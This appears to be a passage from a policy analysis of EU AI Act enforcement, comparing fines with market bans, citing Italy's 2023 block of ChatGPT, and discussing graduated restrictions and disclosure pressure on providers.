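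Losing the EU market would usually cost a provider much more than a fine. If a company earns a share *s* of its turnover in the EU and faces a fine equal to a share *f* of its worldwide turnover, the lost sales exceed the fine after this many days:

**Days = 365 × *f* ÷ *s***

If a provider that earns 20% of its turnover in the EU were banned from the market there, its lost sales would exceed the maximum fine of 3% of turnover after 55 days. They would exceed a fine of 0.4%, which is closer to what the Commission has imposed in practice, after about a week. This somewhat overstates the loss, because the provider would also save the cost of running the model for those customers. Still, a ban of a few months would cost most providers more than any fine the Act allows.

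Italy's dispute with OpenAI shows how quickly losing a market can change a provider's behaviour. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. The authority did not fine OpenAI until December 2024.

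However, a threat also has to be credible. Providers know that removing a popular model would anger its users and invite retaliation from Washington, and that the Commission would have to convince a court that no milder measure would be enough. Fines harm fewer bystanders, and the Commission has imposed many of them. A fine is therefore the more credible threat for an ordinary breach, such as poor documentation, although providers may treat a small one as a cost of doing business.

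The Commission could make its threat to remove a dangerous model more believable by taking a smaller step first. It could restrict a single function, such as running code on other computers, or suspend sales to new customers until the provider fixes the fault. Either step would cost the provider money every day and leave most existing users with a working product.

Opening proceedings may also put pressure on a company long before any penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares in the autumn of 2026, according to Uuk's summary of an article by Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish innovation fund Sitra. A company that sells shares to the public normally has to tell investors about serious legal risks, including an open case that could end in a fine or the loss of the EU market. A provider that gives its model weights away and earns little in Europe has much less to fear from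 a fine or from losing that market.
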